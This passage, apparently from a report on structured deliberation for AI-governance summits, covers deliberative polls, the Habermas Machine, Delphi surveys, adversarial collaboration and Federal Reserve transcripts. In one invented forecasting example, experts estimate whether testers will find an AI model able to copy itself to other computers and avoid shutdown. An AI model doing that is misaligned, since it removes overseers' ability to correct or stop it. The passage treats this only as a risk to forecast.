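| Opponents in like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | 6.15 |
| Opponents in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | 6.32 |
| Opponents in the control group | 4.21 | 4.70 | not asked |
| Supporters in like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | 10.60 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | 10.04 |
| Supporters in the control group | 10.06 | 9.55 | not asked |

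Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only among themselves, though less so than opponents in mixed groups. Three weeks later, 24 of the 86 opponents had moved to the permissive side, by the stricter of the two cut-offs the researchers tried. The share of correct answers on immigration rose from 43% to 63%, with about equal gains in all the groups. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the norms of deliberation curb group polarization.

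The control group complicates this result. Opponents who stayed at home also became more tolerant, by half a point, perhaps because the questionnaires had made them think or because extreme scores tend to drift towards the average when measured again. Opponents in like-minded groups moved less than 0.2 points further than that. Supporters who stayed at home moved half a point towards the middle, while supporters in like-minded groups moved 0.3 points away from it, a difference of 0.8 points in the direction of polarization. Moderation and information seem to have prevented polarization among opponents but only limited it among supporters.

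*Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) describes a later experiment in which groups that were either favourable or hostile to a linguistic minority talked freely or under deliberative norms. The groups that talked freely polarised, and the groups with norms did not. This is better evidence for the effect of the norms than the Finnish immigration experiment, in which every group had them.

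The researchers in the Finnish experiment invited 183 people from each side, but only 86 opponents came, compared with 121 supporters. The opponents who stayed away held stronger views than those who came, so organisers who judged the range of opinion from the people in the room would have missed part of it. People in the mixed groups spoke up more often than those in the like-minded groups, with an average of 71 contributions against 51.

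### Decision rules and who speaks

A group's decision rule also affects how much each member says. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. A dice roll determined whether a group would decide by majority or unanimously. Members then discussed how to share out money they would later earn by correcting spelling errors. They could let everyone keep what they earned, guarantee a minimum, or divide everything equally. They talked for 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. The experimenters recorded each member on a separate track and measured each one's share of the conversation.

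In a group of five, an equal share is 20%. The table shows the average share of individual men and women in each kind of mixed group.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

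A lone woman spoke much less than the men in her group when a majority could decide. When the decision had to be unanimous, she spoke nearly as much as they did, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. A lone man among four women also spoke more under unanimity, taking 29% of the conversation compared with 18% under majority rule. Women in the majority therefore had a larger share of the conversation under majority rule, at least when there were four of them. Groups of three women and two men don't fit this pattern. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that women may need more than a bare majority to benefit from majority rule, or that the result is noise.

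Speaking time matters because members who spoke more were more likely to be named the most influential by others. The decision rule also changed how members treated each other. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that women in groups with majority rule and few women faced more hostile than friendly interruptions and then lost influence, both in their own eyes and in others'. Under unanimity, or in groups with many women, friendly interruptions outnumbered hostile ones.

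Karpowitz and colleagues explain the effect by the norms that come with each rule. Unanimity makes every vote necessary, so members expect to hear from everyone, while majority rule lets the larger side ignore the rest. The unanimity rule in the experiment required a yes vote from every member. Diplomats mostly work by consensus, which counts a silent delegation as agreeing, so the others have little reason to find out what it thinks. A chair who wants the benefit of unanimity would probably have to ask every delegation for an explicit answer.

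The decision rule also has a clearer effect on who speaks than on whose view prevails. Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity may pressure a minority to go along with the group in the end, and one of the groupthink experiments found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous. The participants in the Karpowitz study were all white, non-Hispanic Americans discussing redistribution. It is a guess that a small delegation among large ones would behave like a lone woman among four men, but a plausible one, since both have less status than the others in the room.

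Like-minded groups may also have advantages. Women spoke longer on average in all-female groups than in groups with a female majority, while men gained no such advantage from all-male groups. *Talking with like-minded people*, by Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, suggests that people who find it hard to face political disagreement may find it easier to take part among like-minded peers. A preparatory meeting could help delegations that rarely speak at summits in the same way. The Finnish evidence suggests that a moderator and a balanced briefing would help these delegations gain confidence without adopting a more extreme position.

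### Statements drafted by a language model

Whoever drafts a group's joint text has power over what it leaves out. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) gave the drafting to a language model. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate.

Each member of a small group first writes down an opinion on a political question. The model drafts several candidate group statements and predicts how each member would rank them. It then combines the predicted rankings and presents the top statement. Members rate the statement and write critiques, which the model uses to draft a revised version. For comparison, human mediators wrote statements from the same kind of material.

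The experiments' 5,734 participants preferred the model's statements to those written by people in 56% of cases and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups that worked with the AI mediator became less divided, but groups whose members only shared their opinions did not. A virtual citizens' assembly, with members chosen to reflect the country's demographics, produced similar results.

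The evidence on minorities is mixed. When Tessler and colleagues analysed the wording, they found that successful statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. According to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary of the work by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, participants thought the model presented the majority's position better than the human mediators did. It was not significantly better at including the minority's position. A 56% preference is also modest, though the system dates from 2024 and a current model would probably write better statements.

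The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that, despite much speculation, there has been little empirical work on how well language models perform such tasks. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the experiment in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. This objection matters at a summit because delegates who will have to carry out an agreement together gain something from arguing it through. Members of the experimental groups responded to a statement and never had to persuade one another.

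A more basic difficulty is that the system looks for the wording a group will endorse most readily, which negotiators are already good at finding. A faster way to reach acceptable wording could produce more consensus that hides disagreement. The critiques may be more valuable than the statement, because they record in each participant's own words what the statement gets wrong. An organiser could publish them beside the statement, anonymously if necessary. Governments would also want to know who controls the model. Google DeepMind built this one, and some delegations would not accept a draft from an American company's system.

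### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

People who continue to disagree can still agree about what divides them. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer call this meta-consensus and distinguish three forms. Participants can accept the other side's values as legitimate, or its factual beliefs as credible, without sharing them. They can also agree on the available options and how they relate to one another, while preferring different ones.

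At the first UN Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Both sides could accept a sentence that states the two rankings and calls both priorities legitimate, since neither would have to concede anything. Readers would learn more from that sentence than from a list of points on which everyone agrees.

Voting theory has a precise definition of agreement about the options. Suppose three governments rank three policies for testing advanced AI models before release.

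| Government | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | No tests | Voluntary tests | Mandatory tests |
| Q | Voluntary tests | Mandatory tests | No tests |
| R | Mandatory tests | No tests | Voluntary tests |

Governments P and R prefer no tests to voluntary ones, P and Q prefer voluntary tests to mandatory ones, and Q and R prefer mandatory tests to none. So whatever the meeting picks, two of the three governments would rather have something else. This happens because R prefers both extremes to the middle. If R came to see the policies as a scale from less testing to more, it would rank voluntary tests second and no tests last. Voluntary tests would then beat each alternative by two to one, even though no government's first choice had changed.

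Rankings of this kind are single-peaked: the options lie along a line, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked rankings, some option always beats or ties with every other. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tested whether deliberation brings rankings closer to this pattern. In a Deliberative Poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, half the participants discussed airport expansion first and the other half started with sharing tax revenue between towns. Deliberation had only a slight effect on the airport issue, which people had been arguing about for some time, and a much larger one on revenue-sharing. If this holds for governments, discussion should affect their views more on new technical questions, such as how to test AI agents, than on disputes where they took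 positions years ago.

Agreeing on the terms of a dispute can also shut people out. In the example, a government that cares mainly about access to computing power cannot express that concern on a scale from less testing to more. Whoever writes the list of options decides which disagreements count, so participants should be able to reject the list and have their rejection recorded.

### Delegates under instructions

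Citizens in these experiments did not have to answer to anyone, so participants in Dallas could change their minds about refugees without explaining why. Fishkin and colleagues point out that party discipline leaves elected representatives little opportunity to deliberate in this way, and that representatives tend to care more about winning the next election than about winning an argument on its merits. In the United States, representatives who stray from the party line face pressure from party whips and the threat of a primary challenger. A summit delegate who departs from instructions risks a reprimand and cannot bind their government anyway.

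Findings that depend on people changing their minds, including the convergence in Dallas and most of what the Habermas Machine achieved, therefore transfer badly to negotiations. The parts of the format that draw out arguments and record opinions should transfer better, because delegates can explain the reasons for a position even when they aren't free to abandon it. Officials would also benefit from moderators who make sure a group covers both sides, and from briefings checked by people with opposing views.

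Confidential questionnaires would work less well in a network of ten members than they did with voters. No one could pick out an individual among 526 participants, but each member's concerns are well known, so colleagues could often guess who gave which answer. Asking several people from each institute and publishing only the spread of answers would help. It would also show whether officials within an institute disagree, which a single national statement does not.

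Preparing in like-minded groups may be more of a problem for governments than it was for the Finnish participants, who were strangers to each other and weren't told that everyone in the room was on the same side. Allied governments that coordinate before a summit know they are on the same side, and they value solidarity. No experiment described here tested such a group, but one would expect stronger effects there, given the mechanisms behind group polarization.

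The evidence applies best to people who speak for themselves, as members of the UN's scientific panel do and technical staff of the institutes sometimes can, and least to ministers. But citizens could deliberate on a summit's own questions, particularly disputes over values, such as how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. A Deliberative Poll held in several countries some months before the summit would tell ministers what informed people think and how far they still disagree, early enough for governments to consider the answers when writing their instructions.

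## Delphi surveys and other structured ways of asking experts

In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions more than once without meeting. Between rounds they receive a summary of the group's answers, without names. A Deliberative Poll also has people answer a confidential questionnaire twice, but they talk in between. A Delphi survey lets an organiser consult people who would defer to one another in a room. However, the method's inventors wanted agreement, and experts can agree because they have learned something or because they have seen where the majority stands.

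### The procedure, round by round

Researchers at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, devised the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Its purpose, according to Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. A classic survey runs as follows:

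1. The organisers choose the experts and send each of them a questionnaire. Most questions ask for a number, such as the year in which something will happen or how likely it is.
2. The organisers work out the median answer and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. They send these figures to everyone, without names, and ask the same questions again.
3. The experts may change their answers. In the version described by Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, the organisers invite anyone outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answer.
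4. The organisers pass on the reasons, again without names, and the experts can reply with counter-arguments.
5. After three or four rounds, the organisers report the median as the group's answer, along with the spread.

Dalkey, in *Delphi*, adds that the organisers make no attempt at unanimity, and that some spread of opinion normally remains at the end.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains the purpose of each feature of a Delphi survey. Anonymity keeps dominant people from swaying the others. Controlled feedback keeps the exchange on the subject. The statistical group answer includes everyone's final opinion, so nobody has to give in for the group to produce a result.

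In *The Delphi Method* (1975), a handbook he edited with Harold Linstone, the computer scientist Murray Turoff lists the faults of committees that a Delphi survey should avoid. One outspoken member may take over. Others wait to see which way the majority is heading, hesitate to contradict their superiors, or keep quiet about an idea that might look foolish. People also cling to positions they have taken in public, whereas an anonymous second round lets them change their minds without embarrassment. But Turoff doubts that these faults would do much harm in a committee of about ten people who have enough time and trust one another to keep their remarks private. A technical group drawn from the ten members of the institute network could be such a committee, so it may need a Delphi survey less than a summit does.

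### The bomb estimates

In the best-known early survey, RAND asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

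Nobody could check the estimate, so the narrower range doesn't show that the experts had moved closer to the truth. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) recounts Helmer's report on another early panel. The seven panelists tried to predict the 1952 presidential election, and after four rounds they converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower.

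*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in RAND's later experiments, the spread of answers narrowed mainly between the first and second rounds, after people had seen the group's figures once.

### Learning or conformity

Suppose the true answer to a question is 100, and five experts answer 40, 60, 90, 150 and 200. The median is 90. If everyone then moves halfway towards the median without learning anything, the answers become 65, 75, 90, 120 and 145. The experts' average error falls from 52 to 27, but the median is still 90, so the group's answer has not improved. Experts can therefore converge, and even become more accurate as individuals, through conformity alone. To show that a group has learned something, one has to show that its median has moved closer to the truth.

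Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed experiments comparing Delphi with other group methods. One comparison was with "statistical groups", in which researchers simply combine individual answers. Delphi was more effective in twelve studies, less effective in two, and tied in two, so repetition and feedback usually improve on simple averaging. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods, and they warn that the laboratory versions differ in important ways from the original method. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that there are few validation studies and that these often leave out the relevant conditions. It is therefore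 hard to know which features of the method make it effective.

How Delphi compares with discussion groups also depends on how researchers run the discussions. Sackman objects that a frequently cited study by Campbell (1966) compared Delphi panels with leaderless groups that had to discuss each question for a fixed time, whether or not they had finished. Farquhar (1970) compared the two methods for estimating the work needed for a piece of software, and the face-to-face groups did substantially better.

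Sackman's main objection is that people learn the "correct" answer from the feedback. He compares this to an experiment the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in the 1930s. A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to drift, and people asked alone how far it moves give very different answers. When Sherif's subjects heard one another's estimates, they settled on a common figure within a few sessions, although the light had not moved. The comparison is good for questions on which nobody has evidence, but weaker where some experts know more than others and can say why.

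Sackman describes an experiment by Douglas McGregor that shows how strongly a number can pull people's estimates toward it. In 1936, McGregor asked people to predict the membership of the American Communist Party, which had been about 35,000 the year before. One group answered first without any information and then with past membership figures that McGregor had multiplied by five. Another group received the correct past figures.

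| Information given | People | Middle half of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Correct past figures | 376 | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| Past figures multiplied by five | the same 246 | 160,000 to 180,000 |

In McGregor's study, people given false figures agreed almost as closely as people given true ones. The figures were presented as official statistics, not as the opinions of a panel, so the subjects had good reason to rely on them. But the result means that a narrow range of answers is poor evidence of accuracy if everyone relied on the same source. The same would be true of estimates from institutes that all relied on a developer's own report about its model.

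In a chapter of the Linstone and Turoff handbook, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe giving a panel false feedback about its own answers. Twenty-one members of a transport planning class rated, from 1 to 9, the importance of nine goals for a new road or rail link. After the first round, the researchers altered the distribution of ratings for one goal, keeping construction and operating costs down, so that its average was markedly different. In the second round, a number of people moved towards the false average. The researchers then showed the panel its true second-round ratings, and in the third round most answers returned to roughly where they had been, though the goal's rating stayed slightly lower.

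Scheibe and colleagues suggest that people returned to their first opinion once they thought the group was moving closer to it. If so, participants wanted to stay close to the group's view and were willing to state what they believed only when it no longer set them apart. The false report had only a small lasting effect, but the experiment included just one. An organiser who wrote a misleading summary after every round could have a larger effect.

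For the thesis *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements*, two groups of thirty US Air Force officers judged the same thirty statements. One group received false figures as feedback on fifteen of the statements and the other group on the remaining fifteen, so each group served as a comparison for the other. Officers became less confident in their answers overall after receiving false figures. A participant who has lost confidence may not bother to defend an unusual view in the next round, even if it is correct.

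### Who changes their mind

If the least expert people change their answers and the most expert keep theirs, the median should move towards the truth. Convergence is more worrying if the people who change their answers are those furthest from the majority, because a lone expert with better information would be among them.

The evidence supports both explanations. Dalkey (1969) found that whether people changed an answer depended on its distance from the median and from the true answer. In Scheibe and colleagues' transport experiment, too, people were more likely to move towards the most common rating the further they were from it. They were rating goals, which have no true answer, so only the others' opinions could have drawn them in one direction. Participants' confidence, experience and view of how they compared with the others predicted very little about who conformed.

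Organisers don't always know who the experts are. Sackman describes a survey by Bedford (1972) on the future of communication services in the home, in which 25 housewives and 26 specialists gave very similar answers. He takes this as evidence that expertise makes little difference to social forecasts. But two groups can agree and both be wrong, and the housewives may well have been the better experts on what people would use at home.

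An organiser can test a panel's judgement by including some questions whose answers will soon be known. John Williamson of Johns Hopkins University did this in 1970 with about 50 doctors who looked after employees of the electronics company Philips in the Netherlands. They first estimated how many employees were absent through illness, broken down by age and type of work. When the company's records came in three months later, 12 of the 16 estimates were within 10% of the true figure and the other four within 30%. Williamson wanted to know how changes to the health programme would affect absence, and this result gave him some reason to trust the doctors' estimates of that. A panel on AI risk could start in the same way, by predicting test results due within a few months.

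### Feeding back reasons as well as averages

According to Sackman, Dalkey found that reporting only the group's medians produced as much consensus as reporting the medians together with people's reasons. But the content of the feedback does affect accuracy. In *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970), Dalkey, Brown and Cochran describe an experiment with 20 general knowledge questions. Telling people where their own answer stood in the group's distribution did not improve accuracy over giving them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact improved accuracy significantly and led people to change more of their answers.

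An organiser who wants better answers should therefore ask for facts in the first round and circulate them in the second. Rushing participants makes this harder. Sackman took a 207-question survey that was supposed to take an hour. He finished in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds per question, and told the organiser that he had no confidence in his answers. In the transport experiment, three of the rounds were held in one two-hour class, and participants wrote few explanations. Scheibe and colleagues warn that histograms without reasons can force an irrational consensus that may not last.

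They also found that the participants who conformed most were less satisfied with the process. Because the survey was anonymous, people could change their answers to match the group without changing their minds, then return to their original positions when someone acted on the results. Among governments, this would be another form of performed consensus, and it would be hard to detect because no delegation would have put its name to a position.

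### When to stop asking

Organisers may end a Delphi survey when the experts reach consensus, which Skulmoski (2007) gives as an example of a stopping point. They might require three quarters of the answers to lie close together. If a survey with such a rule ends at all, its last round will show agreement. Until then, everyone has to answer another round whenever a minority holds out. Sackman thought that even stubborn participants would eventually give way to spare the others another dreary questionnaire.

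Suppose sixteen officials rate how urgently governments should require outside testing of AI models. Ten choose 8 on a scale from 1 to 9, and six choose 3. The organisers will stop the survey when at least 75% of ratings are within one point of each other. Two of the six then move to 8, which puts twelve of the sixteen officials, or 75%, at 8, and the organisers announce a consensus. Four officials still think the matter has low priority, and nobody has learned why.

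Scheibe and colleagues proposed ending a Delphi survey when opinion is stable, whether or not people agree. To measure stability, they find how much the number of people choosing each rating changed from one round to the next, ignoring whether it rose or fell. They add up these changes, halve the total because each person who moves is counted at both the old rating and the new one, and divide by the number of participants. For the sixteen officials, the number changed by 2 at rating 3 and by 2 at rating 8, so the result is 4 halved and divided by 16, or 12.5%.

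In their own experiment, some people kept changing their answers even after group opinion had settled, and they treated 15% as the normal level of change. By that standard, the officials' opinions are stable and divided, so the organisers should report two camps. Under the other rule, the same two changes of mind would lead the organisers to report a consensus.

| Goal in the transport experiment | Change between rounds 1 and 2 | Change between rounds 2 and 3 |
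|---|---|---|
| Goal 5 (safety) | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| Goal 7 (appearance) | 24% | 33% |

Ratings for eight of the nine goals were stable by the third round. Only ratings for the goal that the facility should look attractive and suit its surroundings were becoming less stable. The measure misses changes when two people swap ratings, because they cancel each other out. It also shows only that people have stopped changing their ratings, which could mean that they are tired. Still, it lets the organisers end the survey without requiring agreement.

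### Surveys built to bring out disagreement

Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969 and described it in print in 1970. It aims to produce the strongest possible opposing views on a policy question. He wrote that for such questions "there are no experts, only informed advocates and referees". Ten to fifty people take part before a committee meets. They state the issues, list the options, give their positions, explore the reasons for disagreement, evaluate those reasons and then reconsider the options. This should take about five rounds, but organisers usually save one or two by supplying an initial list of issues and options that participants can add to.

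Participants rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility, so the organisers can see whether people oppose it because they think it is bad or because they think it can't work. They also rate how important each argument is and how confident they are that it is valid. Turoff let people answer "no judgment" but left a neutral point off the scales because he wanted them to think until they could take a side. The summary for the last round has to show which items split the group into opposing camps, which drew answers across the whole scale, and which ones few people felt able to judge.

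Turoff also wanted to know whether a disagreement came from uncertainty about the consequences or from the interests people represented. He admitted that telling them apart might require sophisticated methods, because people aren't always aware of their own motives.

The handbook also describes Irene Anne Jillson's 1974 survey of American drug policy, which used the method. Her 39 participants included researchers, administrators and policymakers, both in drug treatment and in other fields that drug abuse affected. They answered statements such as "the personal use of marijuana should/should not be legalized", contributed 184 comments and suggested 46 further issues. Support for legalising marijuana fell from 42% in the first round to 32% in the second, but 81% agreed with a new second-round statement that personal use should be decriminalised. Repeating only the original question would have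 shown growing opposition to reform. By letting participants add issues, Jillson found a position on which most of them agreed, and decriminalisation was a distinct policy rather than a vaguer version of legalisation.

Her survey also compared participants who rated themselves as policy experts with those who didn't. Among the experts, 70% said patients should have to stay in treatment for a minimum time, while 77% of the others said they should not have to. If she had reported a single average, readers would have seen a nearly even split without learning who was on which side.

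Chester Jones, who evaluated weapons concepts for the US Air Force, ran separate surveys at a planning office and three laboratories. In total, 61 senior staff ranked 30 concepts over three rounds. Jones argued that a joint panel would have moved towards a middle position and hidden where the organisations differed. He found that their answers differed fundamentally in several areas, some of them unpredictable. The experts did not appear to favour the concepts their own organisations worked on.

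Separate panels would suit the institute network. Each institute could survey its own staff, and the coordinator could compare the results to see whether two institutes disagree or whether opinion is split within both. As with the like-minded groups in Colorado, organisers should keep the first answers as well as the last.

The disaggregative Delphi, which Petri Tapio proposed in 2003, applies a similar idea after the survey instead of before it. The organisers use a statistical technique to group participants who gave similar answers, then report each group's view separately. This can reveal divisions that don't follow institutional lines, but the organisers have some freedom to decide how many groups to report.

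### Private estimates with a discussion in between

Experts in a Delphi survey don't meet, which avoids the faults of meetings but makes it harder to find out that two people have read a question differently or mean different things by "dangerous". The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Experts study a question and make a private estimate. They then see the others' anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to bring out evidence and different readings of the question but doesn't ask the group to agree. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these.

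Because the second estimate is private, a persuasive speaker has to change people's minds, not just silence them. Organisers also get a before-and-after record for each expert, as they do from the questionnaires in a Deliberative Poll. However, showing experts the first estimates before they discuss the facts carries a risk. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups that exchanged preferences before facts did much worse than groups that exchanged facts first. An organiser could reduce that risk by collecting the first estimates but holding them back until everyone has said what they know.

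### Adversarial collaboration and the search for cruxes

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on research that might settle their dispute, or at least show where they disagree. They agree in advance on what to investigate and what each possible result would mean for their positions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has used this approach with sceptics of AI risk and experts who are worried about it.

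Such an exercise should produce a list of cruxes. To test whether a question is a crux, each side estimates how likely each answer is and what it would believe if that answer turned out to be true. Suppose a worried expert and a sceptic consider whether, by 2030, independent testers will find that an AI model can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. The numbers below are invented.

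| | Worried expert | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe this century, as they see it now | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| Probability that the testers will find this ability by 2030 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Probability of catastrophe if they do | 60% | 11% | 49 points |
| Probability of catastrophe if they don't | 10% | 1% | 9 points |

For an expert's numbers to be consistent, today's estimate must equal *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is the probability of a yes, *a* is the estimate after a yes and *b* is the estimate after a no. For the worried expert, that is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. For the sceptic, it is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Experts whose numbers fail this check haven't yet worked out what they think the evidence would mean.

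Both would change their estimates, so the question is a crux for both, but the answer would not necessarily bring them together. A no would shrink the gap from 28 points to 9. A yes would widen it to 49, even though the sceptic's estimate would rise more than fivefold. To compare several questions, an organiser can calculate how far each side expects to move, which is *q* times the shift after a yes plus (1 − *q*) times the shift after a no. The worried expert expects to move by 24 points and the sceptic by 1.8. A question with a dramatic but very unlikely answer would score low, as it should, because the parties would probably spend years waiting for an event that doesn't happen.

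The second row is useful even if neither person changes their mind about catastrophe. They disagree about something that will be known in 2030, and the answer will give some indication of whose judgement to trust on the next question. A network of testing institutes could publish such a table every year, with estimates from several named camps, and add the results as they come in. The table could be accurate without members accepting each other's estimates, whereas a joint statement on the level of risk would need wording that everyone could accept.

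Officials with a position to protect might still shade their numbers, so it would be better to ask technical staff who answer for themselves.

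## Public and closed meetings: a model of hidden disagreement and its test at the US Federal Reserve

Technical staff who answer only for themselves still care what outsiders think of their judgement. They have a reason to settle their differences beforehand if outsiders can watch them disagree, so opening a meeting to the public can move the real argument out of the meeting. Economists have worked out when this should happen. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, provided a test in 1993, when members of its rate-setting committee learned that there were transcripts of meetings they had thought were private.

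### Why disagreement looks like incompetence

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a committee of three experts deciding whether to change an interest rate. The economy is in one of two equally likely states, and a change is more attractive in one than in the other. Each expert privately forms a view of which state it is. An expert is competent with probability *p*. Competent experts are always right, and the others are right half the time. No expert knows whether they are competent. The experts want the right decision, but they also want outsiders to think them competent, and outsiders never find out who was right.

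Outsiders who see all three views can still learn about the experts' competence, because competent experts never contradict one another. By Bayes' rule, an expert's new rating is the joint probability that the expert is competent and the observed pattern of views occurs, divided by the total probability of that pattern.

1. Any one expert is right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2, and wrong with probability (1 − *p*)/2.
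2. All three agree if all are right or all are wrong, which has probability (1 + 3*p*²)/4. If a given expert is competent, the other two must also be right, so competence and agreement occur together with probability *p*(1 + *p*)²/4. Dividing gives a rating of *p*(1 + *p*)²/(1 + 3*p*²).
3. A given expert stands alone if that expert is right and the other two wrong, or the reverse, which has probability (1 − *p*²)/4. A competent expert stands alone only when both of the others are wrong, with probability *p*(1 − *p*)²/4. Dividing gives *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*).
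4. A given expert sides with one particular colleague against the third with probability (1 − *p*²)/4. The chance that this happens and the expert is competent is *p*(1 − *p*²)/4, so the rating stays at *p*.

Swank and colleagues give the three ratings but not these steps, which follow from their assumptions. If *p* is 0.5, each expert's rating rises to 0.64 when all three agree. In a two-to-one split, the two in the majority stay at 0.50 and the lone dissenter falls to 0.17. With these numbers, the dissenter is still right in one split out of four, so a committee that silences lone dissenters loses some correct opinions.

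The penalty for dissent is harsh because the model assumes that competent people never disagree. Well-informed people do disagree about AI risk, and an audience that knows this should judge a dissenter less harshly. The model's result also depends on experts not knowing their own ability. In other models, experts who know their ability may take contrarian positions in public to look clever.

### How an open meeting creates a pre-meeting

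Now suppose the committee must publish its debate. Two members, whom Swank and colleagues call governors, work in the same city and can easily talk beforehand. The third, a president, works elsewhere.

If the two governors hold opposite views and argue in public, the president's view determines which of them stands alone. Each has an even chance of a rating of 0.50 or 0.17, an average of 0.33. If they agree over lunch beforehand to say the same thing, each gets a rating of 0.64 if the president agrees with them and 0.50 if the president disagrees, an average of 0.57. A pre-meeting therefore improves their expected reputations, as long as outsiders take the statements at face value.

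Outsiders who know about the lunch will discount what they hear. If they know that split governors always agree to oppose a change, they will rate two governors who oppose a change the president favours at only 0.39. But the debate will still be missing from the transcript.

When all three members attend the pre-meeting, the transcript shows them in agreement, and the public learns no more than it would from a closed meeting. When the governors leave the president out, the committee may also make worse decisions. Suppose a change is worth making if two of the three experts favour it. If the governors are split, the president's view should decide the outcome, but the governors have already decided it by agreeing on a shared position beforehand.

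Closed meetings can distort decisions too. Suppose a change is worth making only if all three experts favour it. Outsiders who see a change infer that everyone agreed, and rate each expert at 0.64. If they see no change, they suspect a split and rate each expert at 0.46. Experts who care enough about their reputations will sometimes approve a change that only two of them support. A fully open debate would remove that temptation, because outsiders would judge the experts by what they said rather than what they decided.

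Swank and colleagues conclude that openness does not improve welfare if it merely shifts the discussion to pre-meetings, but their own comparison gives mixed results. When a change should have the support of all three members, closed meetings do better if the members care little about reputation, and open meetings with a pre-meeting do better if they care a lot.

### The tapes of 1993

The committee that sets American interest rates, the Federal Open Market Committee, includes both kinds of member. Seven governors sit on the Federal Reserve's board in Washington, and twelve regional banks each have a president. All of them attend and speak, but only twelve vote at any meeting: the governors, the president of the New York bank and four of the other presidents in rotation. The whole group discusses the economy, then policy, and then the chair proposes a decision.

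Federal Reserve staff had taped the monetary policy committee's meetings since the 1970s to prepare minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had also transcribed the tapes and kept the transcripts. The committee agreed to publish the old transcripts and, soon afterward, all future ones, after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

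Greenspan had warned a committee of the House of Representatives against such a change. He said that members would stop voicing half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*). Swank and colleagues also quote his prediction that members would hold one-on-one talks before the meeting and arrive with fixed positions.

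### Dissent before and after

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage were the first to use the decision as a natural experiment. In *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), they found that publication made members more reluctant to voice disagreement about both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal of where rates might go next. In the published version (2008), they attributed this to members' concern for their careers.

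Swank and colleagues used Meade's record of what members said and how they voted at the 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. They compared the 32 meetings before 1993 with the 32 after, and left out 1993 because it is hard to know what members expected that year. The table covers voting members only.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors' votes against the chairman's proposal | 16 | 2 |
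| Presidents' votes against | 19 | 11 |
| Governors who spoke against the proposed rate | 17 | 5 |
| Presidents who spoke against | 31 | 22 |
| Governors who spoke against but voted in favour | 9 | 3 |
| Presidents who spoke against but voted in favour | 18 | 13 |

Dissent fell in both groups, but much further among governors. The longer record shows the same difference. Between 1957 and 1993, governors cast 204 dissenting votes and presidents cast 169. Over the next twenty years, governors cast only 4 and presidents cast 72. These figures come from *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020), which uses the history of dissents compiled in *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014).

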